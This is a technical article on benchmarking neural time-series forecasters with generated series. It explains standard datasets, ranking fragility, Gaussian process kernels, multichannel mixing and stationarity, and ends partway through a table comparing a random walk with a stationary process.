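# Testing neural forecasters on generated time series with known properties

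## Neural forecasters, their usual benchmarks, and the case for generated data

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly load on an electricity transformer or the daily value of a currency. Forecasting means predicting its next values from its past ones. Statisticians have built models for this since the 1970s, and in the past several years much of the research has shifted to neural networks. Researchers usually compare these networks on a handful of real datasets. The alternative is to generate series from a known random process. The experimenter sets the trend, the cycles and the noise, and can then check which of these each network picked up. A testbed is a set of such generated series together with the procedure for training and scoring models on it.

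### The forecasting task

A neural forecaster takes a fixed stretch of past values, the lookback window, and outputs a fixed number of future values, the horizon. Suppose an hourly series has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the training data. Researchers first scale it to mean 0 and variance 1, by subtracting 50 and dividing by 10. Take a lookback window of four steps and a horizon of two:

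- The window holds 45, 58, 62 and 51, which scale to −0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.1.
- The next two values turn out to be 38 and 42, or −1.2 and −0.8.
- The model had forecast 43 and 44, or −0.7 and −0.6.

The errors are 0.5 and 0.2, so the mean squared error (MSE) is (0.25 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.145. A forecaster that always predicts the series' average would have scored (1.44 + 0.64) / 2 = 1.04. Over many windows this "mean forecast" scores about 1, the variance of the scaled series, if the test data have the same mean and variance as the training data. In real series these often differ. Repeating the last value of the window would have scored 1.25 here.

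Real experiments are larger. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces the usual protocol to Informer, a transformer from 2021. The protocol uses horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps and averages the error over all test windows. Most datasets also contain several variables, or channels, and the error is averaged over these too.

People commonly describe a series as the sum of a trend (slow movement in one direction), seasonality (a pattern that repeats with a fixed period, like the daily rise and fall of traffic) and noise (variation that past data does not help predict).

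### The models

The simplest forecasters are linear. They compute each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the window, and training finds the weights. A window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96 require 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added two variants. DLinear splits the window into a smooth part and a remainder and gives each its own weights. NLinear subtracts the window's last value from every input and adds it back to the output. A third linear model, RLinear, rescales each window before the weighted sum and undoes the rescaling afterwards.

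A multilayer perceptron (MLP) stacks several such layers with a nonlinear function in between. TimeMixer and TSMixer are examples. Convolutional networks slide a small filter along the series, and often spread the filter's points further apart from layer to layer to cover long cycles. Transformers use attention, which compares pieces of the input with one another and weights each piece by its relevance to the others. The pieces are single time steps in Informer, short stretches in PatchTST, and the whole window of one channel in iTransformer. State-space models such as S-Mamba carry a hidden state along a sequence and update it at each element, which takes less computation than comparing all pairs. *Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (Hankemeier and Schilling, 2025) sorts 23 models into roughly these families, plus a few mixtures.

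Pretrained forecasters such as Chronos and TimesFM, also called time series foundation models, are trained once on a large collection of series, and users then apply them to new series without further training ("zero-shot").

The models also differ in size. With an input window of 96 time steps and a horizon of 720 on electricity data, Zeng and colleagues' DLinear has about 140,000 parameters, while the transformer FEDformer has 20.7 million.

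Two preprocessing steps are used across these families. Decomposition takes a moving average (25 steps wide in DLinear) over the input window and treats it as the trend and the remainder as the "seasonal" part. The network forecasts each part separately and adds the results. The names are imprecise, since any cycle much longer than 25 steps ends up in the trend and most of the noise ends up in the seasonal part.

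Instance normalisation rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation. The window above has mean 54 and standard deviation 6.5, so the network would receive −1.4, 0.6, 1.2 and −0.5. It forecasts on that scale, and a last step multiplies by 6.5 and adds 54. If the same pattern occurs 20 units higher, the network receives identical input and the final forecast is exactly 20 units higher. This is useful when the level of a series drifts between training and testing. However, the network no longer receives the level, so it can't learn that a series far above its long-run average tends to come back down. The best-known version is RevIN (reversible instance normalisation), which RLinear uses.

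Model builders disagree about whether these steps help. PatchTST and iTransformer normalise but don't decompose, DLinear and the transformer Autoformer decompose but don't normalise, and Informer does neither. In *TIMERECIPE*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 experiments on such components because, they argue, existing benchmarks compare only whole models and so can't show which components account for a model's performance.

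### The standard datasets

The table lists the real datasets used in almost every paper, with figures from Zeng and colleagues. The last two columns give the MSE at a horizon of 96 for DLinear with a lookback window of 336 and for a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Dataset | Contents | Channels | Time steps | Interval | DLinear | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 0.375 | 1.295 |
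| ETTh2 | As above | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 0.289 | 0.432 |
| ETTm1 | As above | 7 | 69,680 | 15 min | 0.299 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 | As above | 7 | 69,680 | 15 min | 0.167 | 0.266 |
| Weather | Weather indicators in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 min | 0.176 | 0.259 |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual clients | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | 0.140 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | Occupancy of San Francisco freeways | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | 0.410 | 2.723 |
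| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The Exchange row shows that a raw score means little on its own. A rule with no parameters to fit matches the MSE of 0.081 that looks like the best result in the table. On Traffic, the same rule's MSE is far above 1, the error expected from forecasting the mean on data with unit variance.

Real series are difficult to test on because they mix their components. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, give the example of city traffic, which has a daily commuting pattern, a weekend effect and a yearly season, and in which the morning peak changes with the summer heat. If a new model lowers the error on such data, the gain might come from the daily cycle, the weekly one, or a coincidence in the training set, and researchers can't remove the weekend effect from real traffic to find out.

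The noise in the standard datasets is also unknown. Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Benchmarking M-LTSF*, point out that these datasets come without detailed records of measurement error, sensor reliability or preprocessing. A model with a lower MSE may capture the signal better, or it may just tolerate the particular noise in that dataset. On a dataset with different noise, the ranking could reverse.

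Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* that forecasting has no reference point comparable to the 100% accuracy ceiling in image recognition. They calculate that new models improved on the ETT datasets by 14.98% in 2022, 7.77% in 2023, 3.93% in 2024 and 3.51% in 2025. This slowdown could mean that models are close to the lowest achievable error, or that researchers have run out of ideas while still some distance above it.

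Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the floor from data. They took 940 real series, trained five models on each, and kept the lowest of the five errors. They also computed a complexity score for each series: cut it into windows, measure the strength of every frequency in each window, and see how much these spectra vary between windows. (A pure sine wave would score near zero.) The lowest errors roughly follow the curve

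$$\text{MSE} \approx \exp(0.0053 \times \text{complexity}) - 1,$$

with a correlation of 0.78 between complexity and log(MSE + 1). Nearly all channels of ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange fall below this curve, and a substantial share of Traffic's lie above it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first four have probably reached their limits. I​t seems better to read the curve as a typical result for a series of given complexity, since it is a fit through the best scores of five existing models. A stronger sixth model would lower it, and all those channels below the curve show that it isn't a floor.

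### How fragile the rankings are

The standard datasets don't show why one model beats another, and they don't rank models consistently either. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned five leading models with the same search budget on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks in all. The papers that introduced these models had mostly reported wins in a large majority of comparisons. TimeMixer had the lowest MSE in up to 93.8% of its comparisons, PatchTST in 87.5% and the transformer TimeXer in 85.7%. In the joint test, the average ranks by mean MSE ran from 2.93 (PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer) to 3.21 (DLinear), all close to the average of 3 that five identical models would each get.

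Small changes to the test then changed the winner or nearly erased its lead. Over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an average MSE of 0.57, against 0.71 for the runner-up. Without MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings, the gap shrank to 0.48 against 0.49. On six of the standard datasets, the best model depended on which horizon was left out: TimeXer without 96 or 192, DLinear without 336, and iTransformer without 720. Tuning mattered as much as architecture. It cut DLinear's error on Weather from 0.198 to 0.168, about 15%, which is more than many papers claim for a new design. Brigato and colleagues also built their own model, iPatch, which had the best average rank, but a Friedman test on the ranks gave no evidence of any difference among the six models (p = 0.95). A journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the comparison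 to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion.

The margins in current papers are even smaller. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto reproduce scores of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 for three methods from 2025 on ETTm1 at 96 steps. DLinear's score in the table above is three years older and lower, at 0.299, though the scores come from different papers and the lookback windows may differ.

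The lookback window is a large part of the problem. Many papers fix it at 96 steps for every model. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) tuned it for each model and found that this can invert rankings, mostly in favour of models that forecast each channel from its own past alone. They then ran the same ten model variants on series generated from chaotic differential equations, where the variables drive one another. Crossformer, a transformer that combines information across channels, ranked last on the standard datasets (average rank 8.14) but first on the generated series (1.50). DLinear dropped to last on the generated series, with its average rank going from 5.43 to 9.83.

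Abdelmalak and colleagues attribute this result to the links between channels. Those links seem to explain at most part of it, because a version of Crossformer that handles each channel separately came second in their table for the generated data, with an average rank of 2.50. The equations also introduced chaos, so two properties changed at once even though the data were generated. Chaos may favor a flexible nonlinear model whether or not it combines channels.

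Larger and fresher collections of real data help only somewhat. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) drew random subsets from 190 variables in a benchmark that pairs series with other kinds of data. With 10 to 40 variables, about the size of most such benchmarks, the ranking of forecasters depended heavily on which variables were drawn. It became more stable with more variables. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores pretrained forecasters on newly arriving data every week. Over four weeks, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranked first at some point.

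### From simulation studies to testbeds

Forecasting researchers simulated data long before the current neural models. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) singles out a 2022 study by Hewamalage and colleagues, who asked when one "global" model trained on many series beats a separate "local" model for each. They generated series from autoregressive processes (each value a weighted sum of earlier ones plus noise), from processes that switch between such rules, and from chaotic systems. They varied the length and number of the series and how much the series differed from one another. GRATIS, a 2020 system, could already generate series with chosen statistical features.

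The dispute that made such control urgent for neural forecasters began in 2022, the same year as the Hewamalage study, when Zeng and colleagues reported that their one-layer linear models beat the transformers of the time on all nine of their datasets, often by 20% to 50%. On the Exchange dataset, even repeating the last value beat every transformer. When they simplified Informer in stages until only a linear layer was left, its error on Exchange for 96-step forecasts fell from 0.847 to 0.084.

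Part of the gap came from the set-up, which gave the linear models a lookback window of 336 steps and the transformers 96. Zeng and colleagues defended this by showing that longer windows didn't help those transformers and often hurt them. But when both use 96 steps, the linear model scores 0.400 on ETTh1 at the shortest horizon, which is worse than FEDformer's 0.376. The linear model still has a clear lead on Exchange.

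Another of their experiments shows that such verdicts depend on the dataset. Zeng and colleagues randomly shuffled the values in the window. On Exchange, this barely changed the transformers' errors, which they took as a sign that attention loses information about temporal order. On ETTh1, however, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, close to the linear model's 81%, so FEDformer uses temporal order on some data. ETTh1's clearer cycles are a plausible reason for the difference, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

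PatchTST later outperformed the older transformers and usually DLinear as well. But in 2026, *ReNF* reported that a plain MLP with better training outperforms recent complex models on nearly all the benchmarks.

Testbeds address the narrower question of which property of the data favours which model. Janssen and colleagues mention an early one that tested transformers on ten types of signal, with several kinds of noise mixed together. Their own testbed, from 2025, sets the waveform, the type of noise and its strength separately. SynTSBench, also from 2025, adds the best possible forecast as a reference. Sprangers and colleagues' library has 32 generators and can add a sudden break or an outlier to a series without changing the rest. Hankemeier and Schilling created a collection called GP-TimeSet by sampling from Gaussian processes, random functions whose smoothness and cycles the experimenter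 sets through a single formula. By then, the training data for Chronos already included samples from Gaussian processes.

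## How a Gaussian process kernel sets smoothness, cycles and trend

A Gaussian process (GP) is a random function whose values at any finite set of times follow a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). Means and covariances fully determine such a distribution, so two functions specify the whole process. The mean function m(t) gives the average value at time t over all possible draws, and the kernel k(t, t′) gives the covariance between the values at times t and t′. Most people set the mean to zero. The kernel alone then determines what kind of structure the process can have, as *Automatic Model Construction with Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, 2014) points out.

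Suppose every value has variance 1, so that covariances are also correlations. A kernel value of 0.95 between 9:00 and 10:00 means that the two values are close together in most draws. A kernel value of 0 means that knowing one gives no information about the other. Some formulas can't be used as kernels because they imply contradictory correlations. For example, if 9:00 and 10:00 correlate at 0.9, and 10:00 and 11:00 do too, then 9:00 and 11:00 can't be uncorrelated. A valid kernel is positive semidefinite, which means that it avoids such contradictions for any set of times.

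### Drawing a series

A series of n values takes six steps:

1. Choose the times t₁, …, tₙ, for example the 8,760 hours of a year.
2. Fill an n × n matrix K with the kernel's value for every pair of times.
3. Add a small number to each entry on the diagonal.
4. Compute the Cholesky factor L, the matrix with zeros above its diagonal for which LLᵀ = K.
5. Draw n independent random numbers u from a standard normal distribution.
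6. Multiply: the series is y = Lu, plus the mean function if it isn't zero.

This works because the entries of u are independent with variance 1, so the covariance matrix of Lu is LLᵀ, which is K.

Take the times 0, 1 and 2 and the kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two times. Leaving out step 3, the matrices are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 0.135 \\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.607 \\ 0.135 & 0.607 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.607 & 0.795 & 0 \\ 0.135 & 0.660 & 0.739 \end{pmatrix}.$$

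If the random numbers are 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, the series is

- y₁ = 1.2
- y₂ = 0.607 × 1.2 − 0.795 × 0.5 = 0.33
- y₃ = 0.135 × 1.2 − 0.660 × 0.5 + 0.739 × 0.3 = 0.05

Each value is calculated from the random numbers used for the earlier values and one new random number. In the last row, the new number has a weight of 0.739, which is the standard deviation of the third value once the first two are known.

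That weight also explains step 3. If the kernel were much smoother, with correlation 0.995 between neighbours, the last weight would be 0.014, and after about a dozen points its square would fall to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The Cholesky routine then fails. The code in JuliaGaussianProcesses' *Gaussian process prior samples* avoids this by adding 0.000001 to the diagonal, which is too little to see in a plot. A larger addition acts as measurement noise. In the textbook's chapter *Regression*, for example, one generated dataset has a signal of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.01. The computation is the same, but only the larger addition noticeably limits how well anyone can forecast the series.

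Most of the computation goes into the Cholesky factor L, which takes about n³/6 operations on a matrix with n² entries. A year of hourly values requires roughly 110 billion operations and 0.6 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can handle. A series eight times as long, such as ETTm1, would require about 500 times as many operations and 39 gigabytes. L can be reused, so each further series from the same kernel requires only new random numbers and one multiplication.

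Longer series require approximations, and it's then less obvious that the data have the intended properties. In *Provably Reliable Large-Scale Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, Stephenson, Allison and Pyzer-Knapp (2022) propose a strict standard, under which even the best possible test should do barely better than chance at telling an approximate sample from an exact one. One popular approximation adds up random waves, but it needs so many to guarantee this that it takes more operations than the exact method, though it can use very little memory. They generally recommend instead approximating the product of the covariance matrix's square root and the random numbers, without computing the full square root.

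### Smooth and rough kernels

The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

$$k(r) = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here σ² is the variance of the series and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly correlation fades with distance in time. The draws are smooth curves with derivatives of every order. On average, they cross their mean going upward 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of time. With a length scale of 24 hours, that is once every 151 hours, so a typical rise and fall takes about six days. The period is not fixed, so the next rise and fall may take three days or ten.

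Rasmussen and Williams report an objection by the statistician Michael Stein, who considers such extreme smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family. A Matérn kernel has an additional parameter ν for smoothness. The general formula contains a Bessel function, but three cases are simple:

$$\begin{aligned} \nu = \tfrac12:&\quad \exp\left(-\tfrac{r}{\ell}\right) \\ \nu = \tfrac32:&\quad \left(1 + \tfrac{\sqrt3\, r}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3\, r}{\ell}\right) \\ \nu = \tfrac52:&\quad \left(1 + \tfrac{\sqrt5\, r}{\ell} + \tfrac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)\exp\left(-\tfrac{\sqrt5\, r}{\ell}\right) \end{aligned}$$

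A draw from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel has a k-th derivative (in the mean-square sense) only if the kernel's smoothness parameter ν is greater than k. With ν = 1/2, the curve has no derivative and is jagged at every magnification. With ν = 3/2, it has a slope, but the slope is jagged. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential, and Rasmussen and Williams think the two would be hard to tell apart from a finite, noisy sample once ν reaches about 7/2.

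At evenly spaced times, the jagged case (ν = 1/2) is the simplest autoregressive process, long familiar to forecasters. Each value is exp(−1/ℓ) times the previous value, plus new noise, so the experimenter can generate the series one step at a time without a covariance matrix. GP generators therefore include some of the classical processes from earlier simulation studies as special cases.

The rational quadratic kernel,

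$$k(r) = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{2\alpha\ell^2}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

is a blend of squared exponentials with many different length scales. A small α gives more weight to the slow components, and a very large α leads back to a single squared exponential. The table compares these kernels at variance 1 and a length scale of 24 hours. The "typical change" is the standard deviation of the difference between one hour and the next.

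| Kernel | Typical change in 1 hour | Correlation at 24 hours | Correlation at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Rational quadratic, α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The same length scale gives quite different series under different kernels. The roughest Matérn series moves about seven times as much from hour to hour as the squared exponential series. The rational quadratic is just as smooth as the squared exponential over one hour, but its correlation after three days is still 0.18, while the squared exponential's is almost zero. An experimenter has to vary ν to study roughness, while α is more useful for studying long memory. GP-TimeSet has no Matérn series, so all its kernels produce infinitely smooth curves.

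### Cycles and straight lines

The periodic kernel has a period p:

$$k(r) = \sigma^2\exp\left(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi r/p)}{\ell^2}\right).$$

David MacKay derived the periodic kernel by wrapping time around a circle, once per period, and applying the squared exponential kernel to the straight-line distance between points on the circle. Moments one period apart land on the same point, so their correlation is 1 and every draw repeats exactly.

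The length scale here is relative to a circle of radius 1, so it has no unit of time, and it controls the shape of the cycle. A draw crosses zero upward 1/ℓ times per period on average, so a series with a daily cycle and ℓ = 0.5 has about two humps a day. Smaller values add humps, while larger values bring the draw closer to a plain sine wave around a random level.

For a trend, the usual choice is the linear kernel. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, a short practical guide, writes it as

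$$k(t, t') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2 (t - c)(t' - c).$$

Draws from the linear kernel are straight lines. The height at time c has standard deviation σ_b and the slope has standard deviation σ_v, so two random numbers determine the whole series. This kernel is non-stationary because, unlike the kernels above, it depends on the times themselves and not just on the distance between them. Its variance grows without limit as t moves away from c. If σ_v is 0.01 per hour, the line is typically 1 unit from its starting height after 100 hours and 88 units after a year. If an experimenter adds a daily cycle of variance 1 to such a line and then scales the whole year to unit variance, the cycle almost disappears.

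### Why the time unit matters

A length scale is a number of time units, and software has no way of knowing whether the experimenter meant hours or days. Consider a squared exponential with ℓ = 0.5 and observations one unit apart. The correlation between neighbours is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right) = \exp(-2) \approx 0.14,$$

and two steps apart it is exp(−8), or 0.0003. Knowing the current value removes only about 2% of the variance of the next one. The underlying curve is still infinitely smooth, but it does most of its moving between observations, and the recorded series is close to white noise (independent random values).

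The three-point example shows this directly. The random numbers are 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3 in every row, and only the length scale changes.

| Length scale | Correlation between neighbours | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.20 | −0.33 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.08 |

At 0.5, the series barely differs from the raw random numbers. At 10, it's almost a straight line.

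If the experimenter meant 0.5 days and the data are hourly, neighbouring observations are 1/24 of a day apart and their correlation is 0.997. Depending on the time unit, the same value of 0.5 therefore gives either noise, on which every model should do about as badly as the mean forecast, or a curve that can be predicted very well one step ahead just by repeating the last value.

The periodic kernel makes the mistake easy to overlook. Its length scale isn't measured in hours, so with p = 24 hours and ℓ = 0.5, neighbouring values still have a correlation of 0.87. Using 0.5 for both kernels gives a clear daily pattern in the periodic kernel's plot and noise in the other. Hankemeier and Schilling list a length scale of 0.5 and a period of 24 for their hourly data, so the interpretation of their results depends heavily on the unit of the length scale. The simplest precaution is to compute the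 kernel's value at one step, at the length of the lookback window and at the horizon before training.

### Adding and multiplying kernels

The simplest way to give a series several components is to add kernels. If f₁ and f₂ are independent GPs with kernels k₁ and k₂, then f₁ + f₂ is a GP with kernel k₁ + k₂. An experimenter who draws the two components separately and then adds them therefore knows the series' true decomposition into, say, drift and daily cycle. A linear plus a periodic kernel gives a fixed cycle around a sloping line. The variance multiplying each kernel sets how much its component contributes.

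The product of two kernels is also a valid kernel. Duvenaud compares adding to OR and multiplying to AND: a sum is high if either kernel is high, a product only if both are. The standard example is the locally periodic kernel, a periodic kernel times a squared exponential:

$$k(r) = \exp\left(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi r/p)}{\ell_1^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell_2^2}\right).$$

Let the period be 24 hours and ℓ₂ be 96 hours. At whole days the periodic factor is 1, so the squared exponential alone determines the correlation between noon today and noon on a later day. It is 0.97 after one day, 0.22 after a week and 0.002 after two weeks. Today's pattern therefore closely resembles yesterday's but is almost unrelated to the pattern from two weeks ago. In a plot, the peaks slowly change height and shape.

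Adding the same two kernels instead of multiplying them gives a different series, though the two can look alike over a few days. After scaling to unit variance, the sum's correlation with its own past is 0.61 at a lag of one week, 0.50 at two weeks, and at least 0.50 at every lag of a whole number of days. The daily pattern never changes and only the level wanders, so a model can learn the pattern once from old data and keep using it. For the product, the model has to infer the current pattern from the window.

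The units also matter here. If ℓ₂ were 0.5 hours, the correlation after one day would be exp(−1152), which is effectively zero, so the series would have no visible cycle even though its formula includes a periodic kernel.

Multiplying a linear kernel by a periodic one gives a cycle whose amplitude grows with distance from a chosen point, like sales whose Christmas peak gets bigger every year. To get a GP, the experimenter has to multiply the kernels first and then draw from the result, rather than draw two series and multiply them value by value. Rasmussen and Williams note that the product of two independent GPs has the product of their kernels as its covariance, but is generally not a GP itself. For two independent standard normal values, the average fourth power of the product is 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of the same variance, so extreme values are far more common.

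### What the kernel guarantees and what one draw shows

The properties above belong to the distribution, so they hold on average over all possible draws. A testbed often contains only one or a few draws per kernel, and a single draw can look quite different from what one would expect from its kernel.

A stationary series can appear to have a trend within a short window. For example, a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 96 hours has no trend, but a straight line fitted to the usual lookback window of 96 hourly steps explains about 95% of the variation on average. For a window twice as long, it still explains 83%. The series crosses its mean upwards about every 600 hours, so over a 720-hour horizon it turns around while the fitted line continues. A draw from a linear kernel plus a little noise could look nearly the same in that window, but its trend would continue. A model can't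 tell the two apart from the window alone, so it has to learn which it is from the rest of the training data.

The average of a realisation can also differ from its expected value. For the same kernel, the mean over a full year has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 0.17. With a length scale of 1,000 hours, the standard deviation is 0.51, because a year then contains only a handful of independent ups and downs. The training and test parts of such a series can easily have different averages even though the process has not changed. This would favour models with instance normalisation on that draw.

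A longer recording doesn't always reveal more about a kernel. One draw from the periodic kernel is a single random waveform that repeats exactly, so a year of daily cycles contains 365 identical copies. With ℓ = 0.5, a constant offset accounts for about a fifth of the variance, so each draw is shifted above or below zero by a fixed amount that a longer recording doesn't average out. A model trained on this series learns from only one waveform, however many windows the experimenter cuts from it. To test how a model handles the kernel in general, the experimenter has to generate many series with fresh random numbers and measure how much the scores vary between them.

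### Several channels

The obvious way to generate several channels is to draw one series per channel from the same kernel. Hankemeier and Schilling did this with four draws per kernel and wrote that it ensures correlation among the channels. It doesn't. The four series have the same smoothness and the same period, but independent random numbers produced them, so the true correlation between any two channels is zero at every lag. (Reusing the random numbers would be no solution, because the channels would then be identical.)

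The channels may still look related. Over a year of hourly data, the measured correlation between two independent squared exponential series has a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 for a length scale of 96 hours and roughly 0.45 for 1,000 hours. These correlations arise by chance, so a model that combines channels can only overfit to them.

Genuinely correlated channels need a shared source. In the linear model of coregionalisation, which comes from geostatistics, the experimenter first draws L independent "latent" series l₁, …, l_L, each with its own kernel, and then mixes them:

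$$C_i(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{ij}\, l_j(t).$$

Here C_i is channel i, and the weight α_ij sets how much of latent series j it receives. The covariance between channels i and m at times t and t′ is then the sum of α_ij α_mj k_j(t, t′) over all latent series.

Suppose two independent latent series, a slow drift and a daily cycle, each have variance 1. The first channel is 0.8 times the drift plus 0.2 times the cycle, and the second is 0.3 times the drift plus 0.7 times the cycle. The channels have variances of 0.68 and 0.58, and their covariance at the same time is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, so their correlation is 0.61. This correlation also holds for future values, unlike correlations that arise by chance.

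Taga, Ildiz and Oymak (2025), in *TimePFN*, used this method to produce the training data for a pretrained transformer that forecasts many channels at once. Their generator, LMC-Synth, works as follows:

1. Draw the number of latent series from a Weibull distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers), keeping it between a fixed minimum and the number of channels.
2. Generate each latent series with KernelSynth, the procedure from Chronos that adds and multiplies randomly chosen kernels.
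3. For each channel, draw a set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution.
4. Mix the latent series with these weights.

Taga and colleagues also generated data in which each channel is its own latent series, so the channels are fully independent. Real datasets differ in how strongly their variables are linked, and they found that including this independent case gave the best zero-shot forecasts.

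Because none of the weights are negative, two channels can never be negatively correlated at the same moment, whereas real series such as heating demand and temperature are. Allowing negative weights would fix this.

A second limitation is that the mixing formula feeds the latent series to all channels at the same time, so the covariance between channel 1 now and channel 2 six hours later equals the covariance between channel 2 now and channel 1 six hours later. The formula can't generate data in which an upstream river gauge rises six hours before a downstream one. Other channels can still improve a forecast, because two different mixtures of the same drift and cycle are enough to work out both. But this tests whether a model can separate shared components, which it could do well without learning to use one variable as an early signal of another.

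## Which generated series are non-stationary

Forecasting papers often call a series non-stationary if it drifts or its pattern changes shape. The formal definition is narrower, so a test on slowly changing data can measure something quite different from a test on formally non-stationary data.

### The definition, and how to check a kernel

A random process is weakly stationary if, for all times t and lags h,

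- the mean of y_t is the same constant,
- the variance of y_t is the same finite constant,
- the covariance between y_t and y_{t+h} depends on h but not on t.

A Gaussian process is stationary if and only if its mean function is constant and its kernel depends only on t − t′. The variance is then also constant, because it is the kernel's value at lag zero.

Stationarity is a property of the process that generates a series, not of a single series. For example, a process that generates sine waves with amplitude 1 and a 24-hour period is non-stationary if every draw peaks at noon, because the mean is then high at noon and low at midnight. The process is stationary if each draw starts at a random point in the cycle, because the mean is then zero at every hour and the covariance at a lag of h hours is ½cos(2πh/24). A plot of one draw looks the same either way. Draws from the periodic kernel also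 have no preferred hour for their peaks, so a perfectly regular daily cycle can come from a stationary process.

The squared exponential, Matérn, rational quadratic and periodic kernels all depend only on the lag. So does any sum or product of them.

### Two mislabelled kernels

All of GP-TimeSet is stationary, although Hankemeier and Schilling describe two of its five kernels as non-stationary. These are the locally periodic kernel, which multiplies a squared exponential and a periodic kernel, and the "combined" kernel, which adds them. Both depend only on the lag, and the mean is zero, so both processes meet the standard definition of weak stationarity, which the paper gives. The variance is 1 at every hour for the product and 2 for the sum, and the correlation between one noon and the next is the same in January as in December.

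They probably meant that the pattern changes within a series, because they describe stationary series as having recurring patterns that stay consistent, and the locally periodic kernel as producing patterns that change over time. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, built a system that translates kernels into English, and it describes the same kernel as an approximately periodic function whose shape changes smoothly. The shape does change within each draw, but the probabilities that govern the change are the same at all times.

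Hankemeier and Schilling conclude that processing trend and seasonality separately helps on non-stationary datasets. Their generated data can't show this because all of it is stationary. It can at most show a benefit on stationary series with more complicated correlations.

### Changes in mean and variance

Six constructions produce non-stationary series. In the table, "autocorrelation" means the correlation at a fixed lag. The formulas for changepoints and the Gibbs kernel are below.

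| Construction | Formula | Mean | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the mean | m(t) = at, with a stationary kernel | Changes | Constant | Constant |
| Linear kernel | σ_b² + σ_v²(t − c)(t′ − c) | Constant | Changes | Changes |
| Random walk (Wiener kernel) | q · min(t, t′) | Constant | Grows | Changes |
| Changepoint kernel | Two kernels with time-dependent weights | Constant | Can change | Changes |
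| Gibbs kernel | Squared exponential with a varying length scale | Constant | Constant | Changes |
| Warped time | k(u(t) − u(t′)) | Constant | Constant | Changes |

The linear kernel has a constant mean, even though every draw from it is a sloping line. The slope is random and as likely to be negative as positive, so the lines average to zero, and the trend affects the variance rather than the mean. If the experimenter gives every series the same slope, the trend is in the mean.

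Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSynth*, generate a signal whose mean and variance both change:

$$s(t) = (1 + \varepsilon t)\sin(2\pi f t + \phi) + at.$$

If the phase φ is uniformly random and the other parameters are fixed, the mean is a·t and the standard deviation grows in proportion to 1 + ε·t. The correlation at lag h remains cos(2πfh), because multiplying a process by a fixed positive function of time changes its variance but not its correlations. Multiplying a kernel by a linear one also leaves the correlations unchanged, as long as the line doesn't cross zero. Lloyd and colleagues' system decomposed monthly airline passenger numbers into a rising line, a yearly cycle with growing amplitude, a smooth component, and noise that also grew over time. The line and the cycle explained 98.5% of the variation.

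A random walk adds an independent step of variance q to its previous value. Its variance at time t is qt, which grows without limit, so the series is non-stationary. The most similar stationary process is the Matérn process with ν = 1/2, where each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. With a length scale of 100 hours and variance 1, that fraction is 0.990 and the noise has variance 0.0198. The table compares this process with a random walk that has the same noise variance and starts at zero.

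| Hour | Variance of random walk | Variance of stationary process | The same, for draws that start at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 96 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
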